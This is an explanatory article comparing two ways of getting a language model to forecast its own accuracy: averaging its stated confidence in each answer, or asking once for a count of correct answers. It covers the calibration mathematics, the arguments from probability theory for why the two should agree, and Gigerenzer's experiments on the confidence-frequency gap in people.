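# Asking language models how many questions they will get right, compared with averaging their confidence in each answer

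## Two ways to ask a model how well it will do

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its accuracy on a set of questions is the share it answers correctly. A researcher can have the model forecast this accuracy either by asking for its confidence in each answer and averaging the replies, or by asking once how many answers in the whole set will be right. According to probability theory, the predicted count, as a share of the questions, should equal the average confidence. In experiments on people, the count tends to be lower than the average and is sometimes closer to the truth. Researchers have more recently begun to ask whether the same is true of language models.

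Take an invented case with ten general-knowledge questions. Both prompts come from Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. One goes with each question: "Read the question, provide your answer, and report your confidence in this answer". The other covers the whole set: "Answer the following 10 questions and estimate how many were answered correctly". Suppose the model gives the same ten answers under both prompts, and that its reply to the request for a count is 7. The confidences, and the marks a grader later gives, look like this:

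| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Each percentage is an *item confidence*, the stated probability that one particular answer is correct. The *mean item confidence* across the ten answers is 80%, a forecast of eight right answers. The reply of 7 is a *direct frequency estimate*, a single answer to "how many?" expressed as a share of the set, here 70%. *Overestimation* is either forecast minus the true share correct. The true score is six, so the mean overestimates by 20 percentage points and the direct estimate by 10. A negative value is underestimation.

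The *confidence-frequency gap* is the mean item confidence minus the direct frequency estimate for the same questions, here 10 points. In symbols, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $k$ be the count the model gives for $n$ questions. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{k}{n} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\right) - \left(\frac{k}{n} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\right).$$

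The gap is thus the difference between the two overestimations. The true score cancels out, so anyone can compute the gap without an answer key, but it doesn't show which forecast is closer to the true score. If the model had got nine right, the gap would still have been 10 points, but the count would have been less accurate than the mean.

Other papers use different names for some of these quantities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses "overconfidence" for mean item confidence minus accuracy. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses "calibration gap" for the absolute value of that difference, and this term is easy to confuse with the gap between the two forecasts.

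### Why anyone wants a forecast without an answer key

A forecast of a model's accuracy is useful when the model meets a new task, or a changed mix of questions, and nobody has marked its answers yet. Researchers first met this problem with other kinds of classifier. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) gives the example of using an X-ray classifier on data from a new hospital, where its record elsewhere is a poor guide to its accuracy and new labels are expensive. The paper treats average confidence as the natural predictor of accuracy, but finds that it overestimates it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) learns a confidence threshold from old, labeled data and uses the share of new cases above that threshold as the forecast. It also points out that no method can do this perfectly without some assumption about how the data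 have changed.

For language models, the everyday version is routing, which means deciding which model should answer a query. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) describes a cheap local model that handles most queries and passes a query to an expensive model when it is likely to fail, sometimes in a new domain with no labeled data. Routing requires a confidence for each query, but deciding whether to use the model on a whole batch requires only an estimate for the batch, so a single count of expected correct answers could be enough.

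Another way to estimate a model's accuracy is to mark a few of its answers by hand. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* estimated task accuracy from samples of 1, 4, 16 and 64 labeled examples, and the error shrank for every model as the sample grew. If true accuracy is 75%, a random sample of 40 marked answers estimates it with a standard error of about 7 points, so a stated forecast that misses by 20 points is less useful than marking 40 answers. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) trained a second model on a language model's confidence scores and estimated accuracy as well as 40 labeled examples per task would, though no method it tried was reliable in every setting. *Operadic consistency* (2026) came within 3.0 points of true accuracy on average, using a consistency score computed from a model's own outputs, but it first had to fit the relation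 between score and accuracy on eleven other models, which requires an answer key.

It also matters where the questions come from. A *selected set* contains questions a test-writer picked, often for difficulty. A *representative set* is drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all the queries a help desk received last month. A random sample from a benchmark of deliberately hard questions is still a selected set. When judging a probability, a judge relies on rates from a group of past cases, called the *reference class*. For one answer, these might be earlier occasions when a similar clue pointed to a similar answer, and for a count, they might be earlier scores on tests of the same kind. If the questions are unusually tricky, rates from ordinary cases will mislead the judge.

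### Stated confidence and token probability

A model's "confidence" can also mean the probability it assigned to the answer it wrote. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can use them to calculate how probable the answer was. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. Stated confidence, such as "85%", is instead text that the model writes. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call the stated kind explicit and the token kind implicit. In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and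 read off the probability of the token "true".

Stated confidence and token probabilities can differ quite a lot on the same questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model stated confidence above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong, while token probabilities above 80% were significantly more common for right answers. Steyvers and Peters report the same advantage for token probabilities across the studies they review.

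But that advantage depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which kind of confidence had the smaller calibration error. Michael and colleagues ran into a further problem with written reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token C is bound to score high, regardless of how likely C is to be correct.

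Many studies have to use stated confidence because they can't access the model's underlying scores. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used it because most closed models, including GPT-5, don't expose those scores. A model that replies "7" when asked how many questions it will get right is also stating a number, so the like-for-like comparison is with the confidence it states for each answer. From here on, "confidence" means the stated number.

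### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

A set of confidences is calibrated over the whole set when its mean equals the accuracy. Whether the confidences are higher for right answers than for wrong ones is a separate matter, as an example with four answers, the first two right and the last two wrong, can show.

- A judge who gives 50% to all four is perfectly calibrated over the set. The confidences are no help at all in finding the errors.
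- A judge who gives 99%, 99%, 90% and 90% overestimates by 44.5 points. Yet every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and a reader who threw out everything below 95% would keep only right answers.

The usual measure of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The judge who gives 50% throughout scores 0.5, which is chance, and the other judge scores 1. The ten questions in the table form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15.5 of them, again counting ties as half, so the AUROC is about 0.65. Psychologists often call this ability resolution or relative accuracy, and call calibration absolute accuracy.

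A single count has no AUROC because it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. A forecast of seven right out of ten is equally consistent with 120 different sets of three wrong answers. Across many sets of questions, a model's forecasts can still be lower for the harder sets, but calibration doesn't guarantee this. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* found that better-calibrated answers need not give a better ranking of the tasks a model is good and bad at.

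Agreement between the two means is also a weak test, because errors can cancel. Suppose a judge gives the two right answers 20% each and the two wrong ones 80% each. The mean is 50%, the accuracy is 50%, and the judge has everything backwards. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is meant to catch this. It sorts the forecasts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by its size:

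$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is bin $m$ and $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in it. With three bins, the ten answers in the table work out as follows:

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 4 | 92.5% | 75% | 17.5 | 7 |
| 70–89% | 4 | 77.5% | 50% | 27.5 | 11 |
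| 50–69% | 2 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 2 |

The ECE is 20 points. It equals the overestimation of the mean because confidence exceeds accuracy in all three bins. For item confidences, the ECE is never smaller than the absolute overestimation, because it averages the absolute differences, whereas positive and negative differences can cancel in the overestimation. For example, the judge who had everything backwards has an overestimation of zero and an ECE of 80 points.

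The result depends on the bins. Xu and colleagues use ten, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given exactly 100% confidence. An ECE for counts is also hard to compare with an ECE for item confidences. Ten item confidences are ten forecasts, each checked against a single right or wrong answer, whereas a count for the same questions is one forecast, checked against a score in which the hits and misses have already averaged out. If the backwards judge's pattern were extended to ten questions, a count of 5 would have a perfect ECE without identifying which answers were wrong.

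### What varies between studies

Two studies can both report "the model's estimate of its score" and have asked for rather different things.

A model can estimate its score before answering the questions (a *prospective* estimate) or afterwards (a *retrospective* one). Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) collected both in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, along with confidence in each answer. In their trivia study, people and chatbots did three practice questions with feedback, predicted their score on 22 more, answered those, and then estimated how many they had got right.

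A model can also make a prospective estimate after reading the actual questions. Xu and colleagues use one prompt that asks the model to read ten questions and estimate how many it can answer correctly, and a separate prompt that collects the answers. This *answer-free estimate* differs from ordinary item confidences in both the form of the request and whether the model has just answered. Their other count prompt has the model answer first, so it is the better comparison for studying the effect of asking for a count.

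Studies also differ in whether they use one prompt or several. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gets an answer and a confidence rating in one response, then asks the model to rate the same answer in a second call. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer in a new prompt and asks for one of ten verbal grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In such set-ups, confidence can depend on who the answer is attributed to. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers as either the assistant's or the user's, and chat models were more confident in those presented as their own. Separate prompts can also produce different answers. On high-school physics, Claude 3 Sonnet got 48.7% right under Xu and colleagues' item-confidence prompt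 and 42.7% when it answered the questions and then counted how many it had got right, so each forecast should be compared with the answers given under the same prompt.

An estimate given as a count of correct answers can change only in steps of 10 percentage points for a set of ten questions, or 20 points for a set of five. Xu and colleagues tried both sizes on GPT-4o and reported no substantial difference in performance. But on college physics, the model's average estimate after answering rose from 88% with sets of ten to 99% with sets of five, while its accuracy rose only from 70% to 73%.

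The last difference is the scale. A model may give different answers when asked for a count and when asked for a percentage, and models round percentages much as people do. On one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from models built to reason at length before answering. The end points of the scale can matter more than the rounding. Cash and colleagues used trivia questions with two options each, so confidence in each answer ran from 50% to 100%, while the count could go down to zero. People in that study estimated afterwards that they had got an average of 9.7 of the 22 questions right, or 44%, whereas the average of their confidence in each answer could not have been below 50%.

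## What probability theory requires of the two answers

Suppose a judge, whether a person or a model, has answered $n$ questions and gives answer $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being right. As before, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the score is $S = y_1 + \dots + y_n$. The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For one answer this is $1 \cdot p_i + 0 \cdot (1 - p_i) = p_i$. Expected values add up, so

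$$E[S] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\!\left[\frac{S}{n}\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

The expected share correct is the mean of the item probabilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Probabilism and Induction*, calls this "de Finetti's law of small numbers", after the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. A judge is *coherent* if its probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. A coherent judge has no confidence-frequency gap if it states expected values both times and uses the same information.

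The expected score equals the sum of the probabilities that each answer is right, even if the answers aren't independent. With two answers, let $a$ be the probability that both are right, $b$ that only the first is, and $c$ that only the second is. The expected score is $2a + b + c = (a + b) + (a + c) = p_1 + p_2$. Suppose ten answers all depend on one remembered fact, so that they are right or wrong together, with a 60% chance of being right. The score will be ten or zero, but the expected score is six, the same as for ten independent answers at 60%.

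The two numbers can satisfy the rule and still be inaccurate. A judge who gives each of ten answers an 80% chance of being right, predicts eight right in total and then gets five right is coherent, but both forecasts are 30 percentage points too high.

### Gaps that involve no contradiction

The rule connects two expected values held at the same moment. A gap can therefore arise without breaking the rule if the judge learned something between the two replies, or if one of them isn't an expected value.

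The two answers can differ and still be coherent if they rest on different information. A judge who has only skimmed ten questions might expect to get seven right, then find them easier than they looked and give an average confidence of 80%, a gap of 10 points. Something similar can happen when a model sees the questions one at a time for the item confidences but all together for the count, since seeing ten questions side by side may show that the test is hard. But new information is a poor explanation for a gap that runs in the same direction over many sets of questions. A coherent judge's present estimate already equals the average of the estimates it might hold later, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't expect answering to raise the estimate. If answering keeps raising it, the judge has failed to learn from the pattern.

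The judge may also guess, reporting the most likely count instead of the expected count. Jeffrey gives the example that 2.4 could be a very reasonable estimate of how many children someone has, but a ridiculous guess. With ten independent answers at 95% each, the expected count is 9.5, but the chance of ten right is 60% and the chance of nine is 32%. A judge who guesses will therefore say 10, or 100%, while the average confidence is 95%, which gives a gap of −5 points.

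For independent answers this effect is small. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) cites Darroch's theorem that the most likely count is never more than 1 away from the expected count, or at most 10 percentage points in a set of ten and 1 in a set of a hundred. The most likely count is always one of the whole numbers next to the expected count, according to *A sharp uniform bound for the distribution of sums of Bernoulli trials* (2008), and the two are equal when the expected count is a whole number. Darroch also found how far the expected count must rise before the most likely count can change. In the form given by *Why Distance Two Is Exceptional for Poisson-Binomial Point Probabilities* (2026), the boundary between $k$ and $k+1$ is $k + 1/(k+2)$, so 9 can't become the most likely count until the expected count passes 8.1. The ten confidences in the opening example add up to exactly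 8, so if the answers are independent, a judge reporting the most likely count would have said 8, not 7. The limit no longer holds if answers are right or wrong together. For the ten answers that depend on one fact, the most likely count is ten and the expected count is six.

Counting the answers one believes to be right can produce much larger gaps. A judge who is 60% confident in each of ten answers believes each is more likely right than wrong, and so counts ten. The expected number is six, so the gap is −40 points. On questions with two options, a judge who always picks the likelier one would count every answer as right. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) allows for such a count as a limiting case, when there are few questions and the person believes all the answers were right.

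A stricter standard puts the count below the mean. Seven of the ten confidences in the opening example are 75% or higher, so a judge who counted only those answers would reply "7", the same reply as a judge who expected seven to be correct. A judge who counts only answers it is sure it knows leaves out lucky guesses and gives an even lower number.

Rounding can also make the two answers differ. If a model gives each of ten answers 85% confidence, the expected count is 8.5, but a whole-number reply has to be 8 or 9, which is 5 percentage points below or above the average confidence. Over many sets with different expected counts, the errors from rounding to the nearest whole number mostly cancel out, but always rounding down lowers the count by about half a question per set, or 5 points in a set of ten.

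### How much of a miss is luck

Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every answer will miss the score. The variance of a single answer is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and for independent answers the variances add up. If every answer has the same probability $p$, the share correct therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 60% accuracy, this gives the following figures. The last column is the average absolute miss of a forecaster who always says 60%.

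| Questions in the set | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Average miss of a perfect forecaster (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With ten questions, the perfect forecaster predicts six correct answers and is exactly right only a quarter of the time. So a forecaster with an average absolute error of 15 percentage points on sets of ten may be nearly as good as possible.

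The same difficulty arises in the opening example, where the mean confidence was 80% and the score was six. If every confidence had been exactly right and the answers independent, a score of six or lower would still have occurred about 11% of the time, so this one set is weak evidence that the judge was overconfident.

Ranking two forecasts is harder still. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and one forecast is 70% while the other is 80%. In a set of ten questions, the model gets eight or more right 38% of the time, which makes the 80% forecast look better. In a set of a hundred, the 80% forecast looks better about 11% of the time. A researcher can reduce this problem by averaging the signed errors over many sets, because luck cancels out. Over fifty sets of ten, at 60% accuracy, the standard error of the average overestimation is about 2.2 points. But the average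 *absolute* error stays near 12 points however many sets of ten the researcher adds.

These figures assume that answers are right or wrong independently of each other. If every pair of answers has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 15.5 to 21.4 points for ten questions, and from 4.9 to 16.2 for a hundred. A hundred questions about one narrow topic may therefore give a much less precise score than a hundred independent ones. This noise doesn't affect the confidence-frequency gap, because the true score cancels out of it. A study therefore needs far fewer questions to show that a model gives two different forecasts than to show which is better.

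### Calibration error for answers and for whole sets

The ECE of a set of item confidences, as noted earlier, is never smaller than the absolute overestimation. To prove this, let $w_m = n_m/n$ be the share of answers in bin $m$, and let $d_m$ be the bin's mean confidence minus its accuracy. Every answer falls in exactly one bin, so the overestimation of the mean is $\sum_m w_m d_m$. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, and therefore

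$$\left|\sum_{m} w_m d_m\right| \;\le\; \sum_{m} w_m |d_m| = \text{ECE}.$$

The two sides are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. The proof needs each bin's actual mean confidence, and can fail if a researcher uses the bin's midpoint instead. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves a similar bound without bins.

An ECE of 20 points thus means that the mean confidence is off by at most 20 points. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that ECE ignores the direction of the error, so the mean could be too high or too low. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that ECE itself can't exceed the average distance between each confidence and its mark of 0 or 1. In the opening example, that distance is 41 points and the ECE is 20.

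An ECE for counts can be much lower than one for single answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel within each set, as they did for the judge who had everything backwards. Chance can also make it higher. If only one set falls in a bin, that bin's error is the full amount by which the forecast missed. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives an approximate formula for the ECE to expect from a finite sample. For a perfectly calibrated bin in which all the confidences are equal, it reduces to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, times the standard deviation of the bin's accuracy. Ten perfectly calibrated answers at 60% confidence therefore show about 12 percentage points of error on average, and a hundred show about 4. A thousand single answers in a few large bins and a few dozen counts spread over ten bins thus give ECEs with different amounts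 of noise. It is fairer to average the item confidences within each set, then score that average and the predicted count against the same sets with the same measure.

### Does confidence in one answer have to match a frequency?

So far "80%" has meant the probability that one particular answer is right. Frequentists reject this idea because they define probability as the share of cases in a long series. Richard von Mises held that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) applied this view to studies of confidence. He argued that people who are right on 75% of the answers in which they are 90% confident haven't violated probability theory, because confidence in single events and long-run frequencies are different things. He added that de Finetti, who did accept probabilities for single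 events, also denied that experience could prove such a probability right or wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that most of these experiments had told people to match their confidence to their expected accuracy, so overconfident people had either expected too much or misused the scale. They added that if a surgeon tells a patient she is 99% confident of a full recovery, but is right only 75% of the time she says this, the patient has reason to be upset, whatever the definition of probability. The philosopher Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, noted that calibration compares a confidence level that a judge used many times with how often those answers were right, not a single confidence with a frequency. If a judge gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong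 with the judgments, even though no single one was refuted.

Gigerenzer is right that poor calibration isn't a contradiction. The coherent judge who expected eight correct answers and got five made no logical error. The case for calibration depends on what confidence is used for, as with the surgeon, and on what the experimenter asked. But his argument is about confidence and the actual score, so it doesn't cover the confidence-frequency gap, which is a difference between two of the judge's own forecasts.

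Gigerenzer's later argument, in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (2001), is more relevant to the gap. He points out that a single-event probability doesn't specify a reference class. He cites a study in which one group of forensic experts judged the probability that a patient, "Mr Jones", would commit a violent act, and another group judged how many of 100 people like him would. The first group said about 30%, and the second said about 20 in 100. Gigerenzer saw no fallacy in this difference, because people might think of Mr Jones on 100 separate weekends, or of 100 different men. Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, agreed that no rule requires a confidence to match one particular frequency, since more than one usually corresponds to it.

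When a judge estimates how many of ten particular answers are right, though, there is only one frequency to consider, because the count covers the same ten answers that received the item confidences. The judge may well think of similar cities when rating each answer and of earlier quizzes when estimating the count, which could explain a gap between the two. But both memories are evidence about the same ten answers, and a coherent judge would use both each time. If past quizzes suggest that only six of the ten will be right, the average confidence should come down to 60%, unless the judge has reason to discount the quizzes. The count doesn't depend on an infinite series either. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, contrasted the limiting frequency, which nobody can observe, with the frequency in a finite number of trials, which anyone can check.

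De Finetti used a betting argument, known as a Dutch book, to justify requiring the two forecasts to agree. Suppose a ticket on each answer pays \$1 if that answer is right, and the judge will buy or sell it at a price equal to the judge's confidence. In the opening example, the ten tickets cost \$8 together. A single ticket that pays \$1 for every right answer costs \$7, if the judge's "7" is an expected value. A bookmaker can sell the judge the ten tickets for \$8, buy the single ticket from the judge for \$7, and keep \$1 whatever the score, because the payouts cancel. As Jeffrey puts it, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the judge is willing to pay different amounts for the same good, depending on how it is described.

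The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes two ways to resist this argument. The judge can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite sides would hand the judge a sure gain. A more serious problem here is that the argument assumes something very close to its conclusion. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) lists among its premises the "Package Principle", that the price of a bundle of bets should be the sum of their separate prices. Anyone who doubts that the count must equal the sum of the confidences could also doubt this principle. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* finds more value in the argument than most of its critics do, but does not try to show that everyone must accept the conclusion.

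A third argument is based on accuracy rather than bets. Vranas cites a theorem by James Joyce (1998) that for any incoherent set of confidences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true, given reasonable conditions on how to measure accuracy. The opening example shows this if accuracy is measured by the total squared error of the ten confidences (as fractions) and the count. Lowering each confidence by 1/11, or about 9 percentage points, and raising the count by 1/11, from 7 to about 7.09, makes the confidences add up to the count. It also reduces the total squared error by exactly 1/11, whichever answers are right. This is a better defense of the rule than the betting argument, although it assumes that accuracy is the aim. It also doesn't guarantee that both forecasts improve. Because the actual score was six, the change makes the count slightly less accurate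 even though the confidences improve.

All these arguments apply only if the judge's count is an expected value. Gigerenzer asked participants in his experiments, "How many of these 50 questions do you think you got right?" Someone could reasonably reply with the most likely number, or with a tally of the answers they believe. The prompt that Xu and colleagues gave to language models, to "estimate how many were answered correctly", allows the same replies. Asking for the average score over many sets like this one, with decimals allowed, would rule out much of the rounding and make the most likely count a less natural reply. Any remaining gap would be harder to explain without incoherence.

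## The experiments in which people's two answers came apart

The best-known evidence that people's two forecasts differ comes from two experiments that Gigerenzer and colleagues published in 1991. Students in Germany answered two-option questions, stated their confidence in each answer, and periodically estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates after every 50 questions were 16 to 19 percentage points below their average confidence. Whether the estimates or the average confidence came closer to the true score depended on how the researchers had chosen the questions.

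The psychologist R. S. May had found a similar gap a few years earlier. Kahneman and Tversky report that in her study of students' knowledge of psychology, the students got 72% right, had a mean confidence of 81%, and estimated on average that they had got 63% right. Their mean confidence was 9 points too high and their average estimate 9 points too low, so the two were equally inaccurate. (Gigerenzer and colleagues describe May's estimates as the more accurate of the two, perhaps with another of her experiments in mind.) Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, concluded from results like these that people don't estimate how many answers they got right by averaging their confidence in each one.

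### How a cue becomes a confidence

According to the theory of probabilistic mental models, a person asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first tries to answer from memory and simple logic. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can choose Bonn with 100% confidence. Most general-knowledge questions can't be answered this way. In a 1987 study that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, Allwood and Montgomery estimated that people solved about 19% of such questions this way. Memory can be wrong, so some answers given with 100% confidence will be mistaken.

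Otherwise the person has to infer the answer from a *cue*, a fact about the two cities that tends to go with size. One such cue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German soccer league. We can measure how good the cue is by taking every pair of cities in the reference class where only one has a team, and counting how often that city is larger. For West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, it was larger in 91% of those pairs in the 1988/89 season. If a person's experience of German cities matches the facts, the *cue validity* in that person's mind will be about 91% too.

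The person goes through the cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. They choose a city based on that cue and report its validity as their confidence. Heidelberg and Bonn need a longer search than most pairs because neither had a Bundesliga team or was the capital of a German state, and their license-plate codes were equally long. The person might end up relying on the fact that Bonn was then the national capital, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because Bonn was small for a capital. A person who finds no usable cue guesses and reports 50%.

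In the theory, then, people don't weigh several cues against each other. Its authors thought this was realistic for someone working quickly through a long list of questions. They cite an experiment in which people tried to write down every reason for and against each option and came up with only about three on average.

May had proposed a related mechanism for the question of whether Hyderabad or Islamabad is larger. A person reasons that most capitals are large and Islamabad is a capital, so it is probably large, and their confidence is the share of capitals that are large. Gigerenzer and colleagues objected that this ignores the other city. Suppose 80% of capitals are large, and 40% of cities whose status the person doesn't know are large. Then the chance that Islamabad is large and Hyderabad isn't is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, and the chance of the reverse is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. In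 the remaining 0.44, both cities are large or neither is, and the choice is right half the time. The person will be right with probability $0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70$, so a confidence of 80% is too high even if the person has both percentages exactly right. Validities defined on pairs of cities, as in the soccer example, avoid this problem.

A person who uses cues in this way will be well calibrated on questions drawn at random. If they use the soccer cue to answer 100 random pairs, they say "91%" each time and are right about 91 times. But suppose a test-writer picks surprising pairs, so that the city with the team is the smaller one in 40 of the 100. The person is then right only 60 times but still says "91%", because that is how often the cue is right for random pairs of German cities.

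Quiz questions often have surprising answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that a test is likely to include a question about whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, and unlikely to include the same question about Berlin and Rome. In an earlier experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, only 4.8% of people knew that three quarters of the world's cacao came from Africa and not South America.

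### What people draw on when they estimate a score

Knowing which German cities have soccer teams doesn't help people estimate how many of their 50 answers are right. According to the theory, they may instead compare the test with earlier tests of the same kind. The reference class is then sets of general-knowledge questions rather than German cities, and the natural cue is how well they usually do on such sets. The theory also includes average confidence in the answers as a possible cue, which becomes important when the series of questions is short.

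They illustrate the difference with two wine tasters. One brings a bottle from his cellar and the other guesses where the grapes grew. The guesser knows the signs of each region well and can be fairly sure about a single wine. He also knows that his friend sometimes picks an odd bottle to test him, so over many bottles he expects to be right less often than his confidence in each guess suggests. If the friend secretly switches to a random selection of French reds, the guesser's confidence in each wine will be about right, but he will underestimate his score because he still expects tricks.

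A coherent guesser would lower his confidence in each bottle to match, but the theory assumes that people don't do this. When they judge a single answer, they think about cities or wines and don't use what they know about tests.

A set of questions can therefore be typical of quizzes and untypical of German cities. This leads to a different prediction for each combination of forecast and question set:

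| | Selected set | Representative set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean item confidence | too high | accurate |
| Direct frequency estimate | accurate | too low |

The entries in the table depend on people having correctly learned both the cue validities and their usual scores. If people learned these badly, both forecasts would be higher or lower than predicted, but there should still be a gap between them. According to a footnote, the authors worked out parts of the theory only after running the first experiment, so only the second experiment properly tests those parts.

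### The first experiment

Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered 350 questions each. For the representative set, the researchers took the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and asked about all 300 pairs. The selected set consisted of 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920. Half the students answered the city questions first. All the students marked their confidence in each answer in one of seven categories between 50% and 100%, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many of those 50 they had got right. They received no feedback.

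The students got 52.9% of the selected questions right, but their mean confidence was 66.7%, which was 13.8 points too high. Their estimates of how many they had got right were too low by an average of only 1.2 questions in 50, or about 2 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in this average, since 44 students underestimated their score and 35 overestimated it.

On the city questions, the students got 71.7% right and their mean confidence was 70.8%. But their counts were now too low by about 9 questions in 50, and 71 of the 80 students underestimated their scores. One student estimated 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23 for the six blocks of city questions, when the true scores were 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32. The students' counts didn't improve much with practice. In every block, all four groups of participants underestimated on average.

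Two further manipulations produced the four groups. Half the students read a warning that people usually overestimate their knowledge, which had no detectable effect on their confidence. Half could win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. Offering the prize raised confidence by an average of 3.6 points without raising accuracy, and the increase came from students who hadn't read the warning. The researchers didn't tell students what "best performance" meant, so some may have tried to get more questions right while others tried to be less overconfident. The prize's effect was much smaller than the gap between the two forecasts.

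The 300 questions are also less evidence than they seem, because they all used pairs drawn from the same 25 cities. If those cities happened to make unusually easy pairs, every participant benefited. The second experiment kept the same general-knowledge questions but used a new random draw of 21 cities, which gave 210 pairs.

### Ruling out simpler causes

One simpler explanation of the gap is that people don't take "80% confident" to mean they should be right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told all 97 new students, in writing and aloud, that X% of the answers they rated at X% should be correct.

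Students' mean confidence was still higher than their estimates of the share they had got right. On the selected questions, the students got 56.2% right and their mean confidence was 71.6%, while those who made estimates after every 50 questions estimated that they had got 52.0% right. On the representative set of city questions, students got 75.3% right, their mean confidence was 78.1% and their estimate was 63.5%. Mean confidence was higher than the average estimate for 82 of the 97 students on the selected set and for 83 on the representative set.

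The accuracy and confidence figures above cover all the students, but only about a quarter of them made estimates after every 50 questions, so the table below uses that quarter's accuracy and confidence for the second experiment. For the first experiment, it converts the average error in the counts into percentages. The numbers in parentheses show overestimation, and one gap differs slightly because of rounding.

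| | Correct (%) | Mean item confidence (%) | Direct frequency estimate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected | 52.9 | 66.7 (+13.8) | 50.5 (−2.4) | 16.2 |
| Experiment 1, representative | 71.7 | 70.8 (−0.9) | 53.2 (−18.5) | 17.6 |
| Experiment 2, selected | 56.8 | 71.0 (+14.2) | 52.0 (−4.8) | 18.9 |
| Experiment 2, representative | 74.5 | 79.2 (+4.7) | 63.5 (−11.0) | 15.7 |

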